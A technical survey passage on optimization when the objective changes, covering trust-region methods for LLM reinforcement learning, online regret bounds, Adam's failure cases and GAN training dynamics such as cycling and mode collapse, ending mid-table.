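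The theorem requires the divergence to stay within the limit in every context the model can reach. If it does, masking removes nothing because no answer breaks the limit; otherwise, the theorem does not apply. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and use the share of answers that pass as a test of the assumption. They recommend keeping that share above 70%. They also prove a bound that does not need the assumption, but it subtracts the share of discarded answers from the guaranteed gain. Discarding 30% of answers therefore lowers the guaranteed gain by 0.3, on a scale where the return is at most 1.

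Masking also discards long answers more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 broke the limit, independently of the others, masking would discard about 1% of 100-token answers but 34% of 4,096-token answers. The paper proposes variants that correct for length.

Li, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. With PPO's clipping, the gap between the two programs widened and the score fell. Masking kept the gap small and the score rising when it limited either the largest KL divergence in an answer to 0.05 or the average to 0.001. When these limits were doubled, neither worked alone, but using both did. The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the numerical example, so the theorem does not explain why training was stable.

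### Which updates cause the collapse

Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to a small group of updates. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model was known to be able to solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% on them. Methods without a trust region collapsed as the gap between the training and sampling programs grew, even with very small learning rates. So did a method that measured its trust region from probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those the sampling program had used. A stable method also collapsed when they switched it to the recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else.

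They then took an unstable method and blocked only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a badly scored answer. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them prevented the collapse. When the threshold was raised to 0.8, the method still collapsed. This is good evidence that the blocked updates caused the collapse in this setting. The proposed reason, that punishing a high-probability token damages what the model has learned, remains a guess.

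Their own method, DPPO, replaces PPO's ratio with an estimate of the divergence. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. In five larger experiments, with Qwen3 models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than the methods they compared it with. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other measures of divergence. Its best version weights each sampled token's contribution by the token's old probability, so that large relative changes to rare tokens count for less. On average, this version scored 50% higher than a standard PPO-style method on mathematics and 14% higher on coding. The paper's improvement theorem still contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite at γ = 1, so the theorem guarantees no improvement in that case.

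### If the reward changes as well

All of these bounds compare two policies under the same reward. Even when Qi and colleagues scored answers with a learned reward model, they used one model for each comparison. If the reward changes between updates, J changes too, and a drift term appears as it did for an ordinary loss. Let R_t be the reward for a complete answer at step t, and J_t the expected return under R_t. Then

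J_{t+1}(π_{t+1}) − J_t(π_t) = [J_t(π_{t+1}) − J_t(π_t)] + E[R_{t+1}(y) − R_t(y)],

where y is an answer from the new policy. The trust region bounds apply only to the first bracket. If no answer's reward changes by more than a, the last term can be as low as −a, so the return is sure to rise only if the guaranteed gain exceeds a. When rewards arrive at every step with discounting, the limit is a/(1 − γ), or 100a at γ = 0.99.

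A smaller trust region does not shrink this term. In the robot example, the guaranteed gain from an update equals the square of the distance between θ and its best value, which is 0.0225 at θ = 0.1. If the returns could change by 0.01 between updates, the guarantee would fail once θ was within 0.1 of the best value, however small the trust region was.

A trust region does make the change in reward easier to measure. An engineer can score the old policy's answers with both the old and the new reward and take the difference between the averages. Apart from sampling noise, this difference estimates the drift term with an error of at most 2a times the total variation between the two policies' distributions over whole answers. If the total variation is 0.05, the error is at most 0.1a. The engineer can then tell how much of a fall in J comes from the new reward and how much from the new policy,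 but only after the reward has changed.

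## Regret in place of step-by-step descent, from 2003

The tracking bounds hold only if the minimiser moves slowly, and the trust region bounds hold only if the reward stays the same. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, asked what a learner can achieve with neither assumption. At each step t, the learner chooses its parameters x_t before seeing the loss function F_t, then incurs the loss F_t(x_t). A farmer likewise chooses a crop before knowing what it will sell for. The losses must be convex, meaning they never curve downward, and the parameters must stay in a bounded convex set. Otherwise, the losses may change in any way, and an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm may even choose them.

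Such an adversary can always make the next loss worse than the last, so steady improvement is out of reach. Zinkevich instead compared the learner's total loss over T steps with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The difference is the static regret:

Σ F_t(x_t) − min_u Σ F_t(u).

Researchers call regret sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, in which case the learner's average excess over the best fixed choice goes to zero. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) traces this benchmark to 1950s game theory.

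### The distance to a fixed competitor

Zinkevich's algorithm, online gradient descent, takes an ordinary gradient step on the latest loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, the algorithm moves the parameters back to the nearest point inside it. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) summarises Zinkevich's result that the total loss over T steps exceeds that of the best fixed choice by an amount of order √T.

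The proof is short. Let W be the largest distance between two points of the set, G the largest length of any gradient, and g_t the gradient of F_t at x_t. Pick any fixed competitor u in the set. Moving back into the set never increases the distance to u, so

‖x_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖x_t − u‖² − 2ηg_t·(x_t − u) + η²G².

A convex loss lies above its tangents, which gives F_t(x_t) − F_t(u) ≤ g_t·(x_t − u). Combining the two inequalities,

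F_t(x_t) − F_t(u) ≤ (‖x_t − u‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − u‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

Now add this up over all T steps. Each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first and the last, and the total is at most

W²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The best step size is η = W/(G√T), and the bound becomes WG√T. It holds for every u, including the best one.

The proof tracks the distance to u rather than the loss. Whenever the learner's loss exceeds u's by more than ηG²/2, the learner also moves closer to u. The distance can't fall below zero, so the learner's total excess loss is limited. On steps where the learner does better than u, it may move away. The drift term from the descent lemma doesn't appear because the proof never compares one loss with the next. The proof also doesn't use the smoothness constant L, so the losses may have sharp bends.

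A learner that doesn't know T in advance can use steps proportional to 1/√t and keep a regret bound of the same order. These shrinking steps work because regret here is measured against a fixed point; they would eventually be too small to follow a drifting minimiser. For strongly convex losses, steps proportional to 1/t reduce the regret to order log T. Besbes and colleagues report that a modified method by Flaxman and colleagues has regret of order T^{3/4} when the learner sees only the value of its loss, not the gradient.

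### Low regret and a poor fit at every step

In the earlier example, one evaluator wants x = 1 and the other wants x = −1. If x is restricted to the range from −1 to 1, W and G are both 2. For a run of 10,000 turns, the proof's formula gives η = 0.01. The parameter ends up alternating between about −0.005 and +0.005, and the loss at the start of each turn is about 0.505. The best fixed choice, x = 0, has a loss of 0.5, so the total regret is about 50, well below the guaranteed maximum of 400. Yet the learner's loss is still about 0.505 higher at every turn than that of the best x for that turn, which would have had a loss of zero.

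When evaluators alternate, a compromise may be the best a learner can do. Besbes and colleagues give an example where the loss changes only once. It is x² for the first half of the run and x² − 2x for the second, with x between −1 and 2. The best fixed choice is ½, where the loss is ¼ above the current minimum at every step. A learner that stayed at ½ throughout would have zero static regret, but it would have done far better by starting at 0 and moving to 1 soon after the change.

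Dynamic regret uses the harder benchmark:

Σ [F_t(x_t) − F_t(x_t*)],

where x_t* is the minimiser of F_t. Low dynamic regret is impossible if the losses can change without limit, so researchers measure how much they change. The path length P is the total distance that the minimiser travels. The variation budget V is a cap on the sum of the largest changes in the loss at any point, from each step to the next.

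The two measures can disagree. If the loss alternates between 0.001x and −0.001x on the range from −1 to 1, the minimiser jumps from one end to the other at every step, but the variation is only 0.002 per step. Conversely, adding a different constant to the loss at every step uses up the variation budget without moving the minimiser.

Zinkevich's proof extends to a moving competitor. When the competitor moves, its squared distance from the learner grows by at most 2W times the length of the move, so the dynamic regret is at most

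(W² + 2WP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With the step size from the static proof, the bound is G√T(W + P). If P is known, a larger step gives the sharper bound G√(T(W² + 2WP)). For W = G = 1, T = 10,000 and P = 40, the first bound is 4,100 and the second is 900. Later algorithms work without P by running many step sizes in parallel and giving more weight to those that have done best.

### How much change is too much

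Suppose an adversary tosses a coin at every step and sets the loss to cx or −cx, with x between −1 and 1. The learner has to choose x before the toss, so its expected loss is zero whatever it chooses, while the minimum is always −c. Over T steps, the expected dynamic regret is cT and the variation is at most 2cT. A smaller c reduces both, but they still grow in proportion to T.

Besbes and colleagues prove that if the variation budget grows in proportion to T, so does the worst-case dynamic regret of every method, and that some method has sublinear regret if the budget grows more slowly than T. This agrees with the tracking bounds. Under steady drift they level off at a positive error, and a constant error at every step adds up to regret proportional to T.

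Their method takes any algorithm with low static regret and restarts it every Δ steps. Within one batch of Δ steps, let V_j be the variation. The minimiser of the batch's first loss is a fixed choice, and on any later loss in the batch it is worse than the current minimum by at most 2V_j. It may have become worse by V_j since the first step, and its rival may have become better by V_j. Over the whole run, the best fixed choices for the batches therefore lose at most 2ΔV to the moving minimiser. With online gradient descent inside each batch, the dynamic regret is at most

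(T/Δ)·WG√Δ + 2ΔV.

Take a million steps with W = G = 1 and a total variation of V = 1:

| Batch length Δ | Regret within batches | Cost of drift | Total | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 200 | 100,200 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 2,000 | 33,623 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 200,000 | 203,162 | 0.203 |

Short batches give the algorithm too little time to learn, and long ones make it rely too much on old losses. Besbes and colleagues recommend a batch length of Δ = (T/V)^{2/3}, which is 10,000 here. Without drift, the bound would be 0.001 per step, so an average drift of one millionth per step makes the guarantee thirty times weaker.

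Online gradient descent doesn't need the restarts. If its step size is constant and each batch continues from the last parameters of the one before, a restart changes nothing, and the batches exist only in the proof. The important change is the larger step size, W/(G√Δ), which is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Besbes and colleagues also prove directly that a constant step proportional to (V/T)^{1/3} achieves the same rate.

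They compare the best achievable regret for a fixed loss and for a changing one. The last column gives the orders of magnitude for T = 1,000,000 and V = 1, without constants:

| Losses | What the learner sees | Fixed loss | Changing loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy gradient | √T | V^{1/3}T^{2/3} | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Strongly convex | Noisy gradient | log T | √(VT) | 14 and 1,000 |
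| Strongly convex | Noisy loss value | √T | V^{1/3}T^{2/3} | 1,000 and 10,000 |

No method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. Besbes and colleagues showed this by letting the adversary choose at random between two nearly flat losses at the start of each batch. The losses are so similar that the noise hides which one is in use until the batch is nearly over. For convex losses with noisy gradients, the extra regret caused by change disappears only if the total variation over the run is below about 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million steps.

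The recommended batch length depends on V, which the learner has to know or guess. Suppose the learner sees only noisy values of strongly convex losses and tunes its batches for a constant V, but the true variation grows as T^{1/4}. The regret bound is then of order T^{11/12} instead of the T^{3/4} that correct tuning would give, a factor of ten at a million steps. If the variation grows as T^{1/3} or faster, regret is no longer guaranteed to be sublinear.

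The bounds hold even if an adversary reacts to the learner's past choices, as long as the total variation stays within V. But the benchmark then evaluates the competitor on losses that arose in response to the learner, even though a different sequence of choices would have produced different losses.

### Adam on a repeating sequence

In the regret proof, the distances cancel if the step size is constant, and they cancel well enough if it only shrinks. Adam doesn't satisfy this condition. It divides each gradient by the square root of v, a running average of recent squared gradients, so its effective step size grows again when v decays after a large gradient.

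Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that the 2015 convergence proof for Adam did not account for this. Their counterexample has one parameter, x, between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, where C is greater than 2. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1 and the worst is x = +1.

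Adam goes to +1. In the version that Reddi and colleagues analyse, there is no momentum, and v keeps a fraction β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) of its old value at each step. With C = 3, β₂ is 0.1. Once v has settled into its cycle, the moves are as follows, in multiples of the nominal step size and before the limits at −1 and 1 apply:

| Loss | Gradient | √v | Adam's move | Move with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
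| 3x | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −x | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −x | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Total | 1 | | +0.68 | −0.35 |

The large gradient is three times the size of each small one and points the right way, but Adam divides it by a much larger number, so the two small gradients outweigh it. Plain gradient descent would move by −3, +1 and +1, a total of −1. With Adam, every cycle adds at least 2C − 4 to the regret, so the average regret never goes to zero.

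The usual β₂ of 0.999 gives Adam a much longer memory than 0.1 does, which helps, but Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed β₂ below 1, with the usual limits on momentum, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. In their experiment, with β₂ = 0.99 and momentum of 0.9, the loss was 1010x once every 101 steps and −10x otherwise, and Adam again went to the worst point. It also did so when the large gradient arrived at random, with a probability of 1% at each step. The distribution of losses never changes in that version, so rare, informative gradients can make Adam fail even without drift.

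Their repair, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one, so the effective step size can never grow. In the table, this reduces the two wrong moves from 0.76 and 0.97 to 0.35 each, and the parameter heads for −1. Reddi and colleagues prove a regret bound for AMSGrad on convex losses. Their proof requires the momentum to fade over time, although in practice people usually keep it constant. AMSGrad also did better than Adam in their small image-classification experiments. But *AdaX* (2020) proves that for every β₂ there is a problem on which AMSGrad never reaches the solution either.

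### Losses that are not convex

The loss of a neural network can dip below its tangents, so the second inequality in Zinkevich's proof fails. Finding even the best fixed choice is usually intractable. A weaker goal is to keep the gradient small. Adding up the one-step inequality for a changing loss is enough for this, because the losses cancel in pairs, as the distances did before. With noisy gradients, the sum leads to the three-part bound of Margapuri and Teber. Without noise and with η = 1/L, it gives

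average of ‖∇F_t(x_t)‖² ≤ 2L(F_1(x_1) − F_inf)/T + 2L × (average of δ_t),

where F_inf is again a lower bound on the losses and δ_t the largest change in the loss at any parameters from one step to the next. If δ_t counts only the change at the parameters the learner has actually reached, the corresponding bound for η = 0.1 is exact for the two evaluators in the long run. A drift of 0.105 per turn keeps the squared gradient at 1.108 forever.

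Using the largest change in the loss at any point is safer but can be very pessimistic. For the loss ½(x − a)² on the whole line, even a tiny change in a makes δ_t infinite, because the change in the loss grows without limit as x moves away from the minimum. Adding a constant to the loss also counts toward δ_t, even though it doesn't affect any gradient.

*A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, 2026) avoids both problems by measuring how much the gradients change over time on a bounded set of parameters. Hallak measures failure at each step by the distance a gradient step would move the parameters, divided by the step size. In the simplest case, away from the edge of the set, this is the length of the gradient. Hallak calls the sum over all T steps the local regret, and proves that an adversary free to choose any linear losses with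 bounded slopes can make it grow in proportion to T, whatever the learner does.

If the total change in the gradients is of order √T, two methods have sublinear local regret. One keeps taking steps on the current loss until the gradient is small enough, then moves to the next loss. Its local regret is of order √T, but it may need on the order of T² gradient evaluations. The other takes a single step on each loss, and its bound is of order T^{3/4}. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the first method reduces the average failure to 0.01 with up to 100 million gradient evaluations, and the second reduces it to 0.1 with 10,000. Hallak assumes that the losses are smooth and bounded. The theory doesn't cover the two evaluators, because the gradient changes by 2 at every turn.

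Earlier work on non-convex losses measured the gradient of the average of the last few losses. Hallak objects that if the loss alternates between Mx and −Mx, that average is zero everywhere, so a learner that stays at x = 0 gets a perfect score even though its loss is M worse than the best possible at every step. This is a good objection if the learner should minimise the current loss, but the averaged loss is the better measure if the learner should find a compromise between evaluators who take turns. In that case, dynamic regret penalises the learner for not switching sides at every turn.

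Some evaluators give a score but no gradient. Robert and Bianchin (2026), in *Direct Search Methods for Online Nonconvex Optimization Under Inexact Bandit Feedback*, analyse a method for this case. It scores the current parameters, makes a random change of typical length r, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score is no worse. The loss may change between the two scores, so the method can accept a bad change because the evaluator has become more lenient. For p parameters, the smallest expected gradient length during the run is at most

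√(2πp)·[2(F_0(x_0) − F_inf)/(rT) + Lr/4 + 4(drift + error)/(rT)],

where the drift and the scoring error are totals over the run.

If the drift and error together are at most d per step, the best accuracy this theorem guarantees is 3√(2πpLd). With L = 1 and d = 0.0001, that is 0.24 for p = 10 parameters and 2.4 for p = 1,000. Random changes that shrink over time can bring the bound to zero, but only if the total drift and error grow more slowly than √T. The theorem also requires the drift to be finite over all possible parameters, so it does not apply to the moving parabola on the whole line.

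### Single steps and the last model

A regret bound limits a total, so individual steps can still be bad. With W = G = 1 and T = 10,000, Zinkevich's bound allows a static regret of 100. The last 100 models could each be worse than the best fixed choice by 1, the largest difference possible, without violating the bound. The bound on the average squared gradient also allows bad steps. It implies that the gradient was small at some step but doesn't identify which one, and parameters that suited the loss at that step may do badly on the next loss.

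For a fixed convex loss, a simple remedy is to use the average of all the parameters in the run, whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most the average regret, here 0.01. This no longer works when the loss changes. In the example with a single change, a learner that follows the minimiser from 0 to 1 has an average parameter of about ½, whose loss is ¼ above the current minimum in both halves of the run. Longest path search's blog post *Another short proof of OCO and miscellanea* points out that even in a run with low regret, both the last and the average parameters can be very far from the best ones unless the losses meet further conditions.

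An engineer who has to release the final model needs to either test it on the current loss or rely on a tracking bound. A tracking bound limits the expected error at each step, but it requires strong convexity and slow drift.

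## Cycling and mode collapse when the loss is set by an opponent, from 2014

A regret bound holds against any sequence of convex losses, even one that an adversary picks. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the adversary is a second network that also learns by gradient descent. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs as a way to produce realistic data such as images. A generator network G turns random numbers z into images. A discriminator network D receives real and generated images and estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

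Both networks train on the same quantity,

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average is over real images and the second over random inputs. The discriminator changes its parameters to raise V, and the generator changes its own to lower V. Each player's drift term is therefore the other player's progress, and every successful step by the discriminator raises the generator's loss.

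Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step. For each image, the best discriminator outputs p_data/(p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of that image under the real data and under the generator. Substituting this into V leaves a function of p_g alone. This function equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are equal. The generator's loss is then fixed and convex in p_g, so small enough steps lead to the real distribution.

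Real training departs from the proof in two ways. In the experiments in "Generative Adversarial Nets", the discriminator took only one step for each generator step. The proof also changes p_g directly, whereas training changes the generator's parameters, and V is generally not convex in them.

### The symmetry test

A changing loss would do no harm if both players' updates happened to follow the gradient of one fixed function, called a potential function. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, give a test for this, which first appeared in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018). Suppose one player controls x and lowers a loss ℓ₁(x, y), while the other controls y and lowers ℓ₂(x, y). Put the two slopes that the players follow into one vector,

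ξ = (∂ℓ₁/∂x, ∂ℓ₂/∂y),

and let J be the matrix of derivatives of ξ. If ξ is the gradient of some function φ, then J contains the second derivatives of φ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for second derivatives, so J must be symmetric. Conversely, if J is symmetric everywhere, a potential exists. Simultaneous steps by the players are then ordinary gradient descent on φ, and the descent lemma applies again.

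The test depends on the two off-diagonal entries of J. One measures how x's slope changes when y moves, and the other measures how y's slope changes when x moves. In a zero-sum game, where ℓ₂ = −ℓ₁, these entries are always equal and opposite, so the game passes the test only if neither player's move affects the other's slope. The updates of temporal-difference learning generally fail the test too.

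A game that fails the test has no potential function, but some other quantity may still fall at every step. For example, in the zero-sum game with ℓ₁ = ½x² + xy − ½y², the matrix J is not symmetric, but with η = 0.1 each pair of steps reduces the squared distance from the solution, (0, 0), by 18%. The problem is worst when J is purely antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns changes its sign. Letcher and colleagues call these games Hamiltonian, after the equations physicists use for systems that conserve energy. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) notes that gradient descent converges on potential games but can fail to converge on Hamiltonian ones.

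*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) points out that not every game is the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. Any matrix can be split into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, but for a game's matrix the split depends on the choice of coordinates, and the two parts need not belong to any actual games.

### Going round in circles

The simplest Hamiltonian game is f = xy, where one player lowers f by changing x and the other raises it by changing y. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) sets it as an exercise. The solution is (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving alone. With infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the solution, x² + y², then changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players circle the solution forever at a constant distance.

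Simultaneous steps of size η give

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηy_t, y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_t.

Squaring and adding the updated x and y shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of exactly 1 + η² with each step. At η = 0.1 that is 1% per step, so the squared distance doubles in about 70 steps. The distance grows because each gradient step moves along the tangent to the circle and therefore always ends slightly outside it. Yet each player's loss is linear in the parameter that player controls, so L is zero and the descent lemma would allow a step of any size.

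Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. At η = 0.01, the squared distance takes about 6,900 steps to double, and a full circle takes 628 steps, compared with 63 at η = 0.1. The squared distance grows by 6% per circle at η = 0.01 and by 87% at η = 0.1.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the players take turns, with y responding to the new x, then x and y stay bounded but do not converge. The quantity x² − ηxy + y² never changes, so for η below 2 the point (x, y) stays on an ellipse.

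A GAN with two parameters behaves in almost the same way. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, call it the Dirac-GAN. Every real data point is at 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through 0 with slope ψ. The generator should reach θ = 0, and the discriminator should then be flat. But the slope keeps getting steeper until θ reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past 0. The slope then has to reverse, and the process repeats.

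With the original GAN loss, θ² + ψ² stays constant in continuous time. With simultaneous steps, it grows at any learning rate η, and near the solution each step multiplies it by about 1 + η²/4. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended a different generator loss in practice, because the original gives the generator almost no gradient when the discriminator assigns all generated samples a near-zero probability of being real. Mescheder and colleagues found that the recommended loss converges in continuous time, but extremely slowly.

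How well the Dirac-GAN represents real GANs depends on the data. Earlier work had proved that GANs converge when they start near the equilibrium, if the real data and the generator's output spread over the whole space of possible data. Photographs probably don't fill that space, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. If the data occupy only a thin surface in the space, training doesn't force the discriminator's output to be flat in the directions that lead off the surface, and any slope there can push the generator away from the data.

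### Collapse onto one output

Circling can also show up as a loss of variety. Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, and the generator currently produces 60% cats. The best discriminator rates cats as 45% likely to be real and dogs as 56%. If the discriminator is then frozen, the generator does best by producing only dogs, which lowers the part of V it can influence from −0.69 to −0.81.

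Now that all the generated images are dogs, the discriminator adapts by lowering its rating for dogs to 33%, and the generator's loss rises to −0.41, well above where it started. The discriminator now rates cats as certain to be real, so the generator switches to cats. Generating only one kind of image at a time is called mode collapse, where the modes are the separate kinds of output, here cats and dogs.

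The same mechanism works with any number of modes. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues note that the generator's best reply to any fixed discriminator is to put all its probability on the single output the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Each ordinary generator step moves partway towards that reply. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned in 2014 that a generator could collapse if it trained too much between discriminator updates.

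The tutorial explains mode collapse by which network moves last. If the discriminator moves last, the generator does best by matching the data, but if the generator moves last, it can fool the discriminator with a single output. Gradient steps don't specify an order, and in practice they often behave as if the generator moved last. The tutorial reports that complete collapse was rare even then, but partial collapse was common, with many images sharing the same colours or showing the same dog from different angles.

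Metz and colleagues demonstrated the cycle on two-dimensional training data that formed eight tight clusters, evenly spaced around a ring. An ordinary GAN put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved from cluster to cluster throughout training.

Their remedy, unrolling, accounts for the discriminator's response when updating the generator. Before each generator step, the algorithm simulates K further discriminator steps. It computes the generator's loss against the resulting discriminator, and the gradient includes the effect of the generator's parameters on those simulated steps. The real discriminator then takes only one step. With K = 10, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

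In the game f = xy, K simulated steps change y to y + Kηx, so the first player's loss becomes xy + Kηx². The new term pulls x towards zero. With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution eventually shrinks by 1% per step for K = 1 and by about 19% for K = 10.

Metz and colleagues also built images from three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many of them each generator produced. Reasonably large networks covered all 1,000 without unrolling, so they used small ones:

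| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling helped more when the discriminator was weaker, but even ten steps left many combinations missing. A single step made results with the larger network slightly worse, although the difference is within the variation between runs. The computation needed for each training step grows in proportion to the number of unrolling steps.

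### Averaging the players

Circling has a simple cure on paper, because the centre of a circle is the average of its points. Zinkevich's regret bound makes this precise. Let f be convex in x and concave in y, and let each player's parameters stay in a bounded set. Add the two players' regrets over T steps. The losses they actually incurred cancel, since one player's loss is the other's gain, and dividing by T leaves

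max_y f(x̄, y) − min_x f(x, ȳ) ≤ (Regret_x + Regret_y)/T,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the run. The left side is the total that the two players could gain by deviating from the averages, and it is zero only at a solution. If each regret is at most WG√T, the gap is at most 2WG/√T.

This is consistent with the result of Gidel and colleagues that the average of simultaneous steps diverges for f = xy, because they use a constant step size and unbounded parameters. The regret proof uses steps of order 1/√T. With a step size of η = 1/√T, the squared distance from the solution grows over the whole run by a factor of (1 + 1/T)^T, which is never more than 2.72. Gidel and colleagues also show that with alternating steps, the average approaches the solution at a distance of order 1/(ηt), even when η is constant.

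For neural networks the guarantee no longer holds, because V is not convex in the generator's parameters. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, therefore argue for algorithms whose last iterate converges. Metz and colleagues tested an alternative to averaging parameters, training a generator on the ring against several past discriminators at once. Training was no more stable, and older discriminators made it worse. They suspect that the generator moved to regions where the old discriminators had never trained.

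### Steps that anticipate the opponent

An opponent who follows a gradient moves predictably, which an algorithm can exploit. The extragradient method, published by Korpelevich in 1976, takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the original position. In the game f = xy with η = 0.1, a plain step from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1), which is further from the solution. The gradients at (1, 0.1) also move x by −0.01, so the extragradient step leads to (0.99, 0.1), which is closer. Each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴.

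The extragradient method computes two gradients for every step. The optimistic method needs only one, because it extrapolates from the previous gradient:

x_{t+1} = x_t − 2η∇_x f(x_t, y_t) + η∇_x f(x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}),

with the signs reversed for y. Starting at a distance of 1 with η = 0.1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Squared distance after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
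| Simultaneous | 2.70 | 20,959 |
| Alternating | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Optimistic | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the last iterate of the optimistic method converges on games of the form xᵀAy, and *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved that it does so exponentially fast when A is square and invertible. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extended convergence to a class of games called coherent, some of which are not convex-concave. The gains in GANs were modest, with Gidel and colleagues improving two standard measures of image quality by 4 to 6% on small photographs.

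Letcher and colleagues proposed another correction, symplectic gradient adjustment, which uses the antisymmetric part of J to turn each step inwards. In the game f = xy, the added term points straight at the solution. The method converged quickly on a grid of 16 clusters, where simultaneous gradient descent failed completely. For general games, they proved convergence only from starting points near a stable solution.

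The theory for convex-concave games is now close to complete. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. In the worst case, the gap at the last iterate after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for both the extragradient and the optimistic method, and analyses published in 2022 showed that this rate is exact. Accelerated versions achieve 1/T, which no method based on gradients alone can beat. After 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, the gap is 0.0001 with acceleration and 0.01 without it.

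Cai and colleagues also found a way to turn convergence of the average into convergence of the last iterate. Each player plays the running average of the strategies that an ordinary learning algorithm has proposed. If payoffs are linear in each side's strategy, the player can calculate by subtraction the payoffs that the opponent's newest proposal would have produced, and pass them to the algorithm. One result is that each player's dynamic regret grows only with the logarithm of T. This depends on the opponent running a known algorithm, because no algorithm can guarantee such slow growth against an arbitrary adversary. The method also requires linear payoffs, which neural networks do not have.

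### Damping the discriminator

Another approach changes the game so that training stops cycling. Mescheder and colleagues add a penalty to the discriminator's loss, equal to γ/2 times the squared slope of its output with respect to the image. In the Dirac-GAN this is ½γψ². The penalty doesn't move the solution, because the discriminator should be flat there anyway.

Adding ½γy² to the second player's loss in f = xy has the effect of friction on a swinging weight. With simultaneous steps, the squared distance eventually changes by a factor of

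1 − ηγ + η²

per step, as long as γ is at most 2. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, it shrinks by 9% per step. If γ is smaller than η, the friction is too weak and the players still spiral outwards.

For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to a solution, the steps are small enough, and the generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly. Applying the penalty to only real images (R1) or only generated images (R2) is enough. Training with a popular earlier penalty, which pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0, does not converge on the Dirac-GAN, because that penalty keeps the discriminator tilted even when the generator is exactly right.

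Training the discriminator faster than the generator needs less computation and should keep the discriminator near its optimum, as the 2014 proof requires. Martin Heusel and colleagues proved in 2017 that using two different speeds can lead to a local solution, but they assumed that the best discriminator changes continuously with the generator. In the Dirac-GAN, no best discriminator exists unless θ = 0, since a steeper slope is always better, and Mescheder and colleagues found that different speeds did not help. The game f = xy shows why. If the players use step sizes a and b, the quantity bx² + ay² grows by a factor of 1 + ab at every simultaneous step, so the growth rate depends only on the product of the step sizes.

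*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) still uses these penalties, combined with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one. With the classic loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. Comparing pairs keeps a boundary near every real image, which makes it harder for the generator to ignore whole groups of them. Earlier work had shown that this relativistic loss has no local minima that correspond to missing modes. The 2025 paper shows that gradient descent on this loss can still fail to converge, and proves that adding either R1 or R2 makes it converge from starting points near the solution.

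Their experiment on the 1,000 digit combinations shows how little a local proof can promise:

| Loss | Penalty | Combinations covered | KL divergence from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
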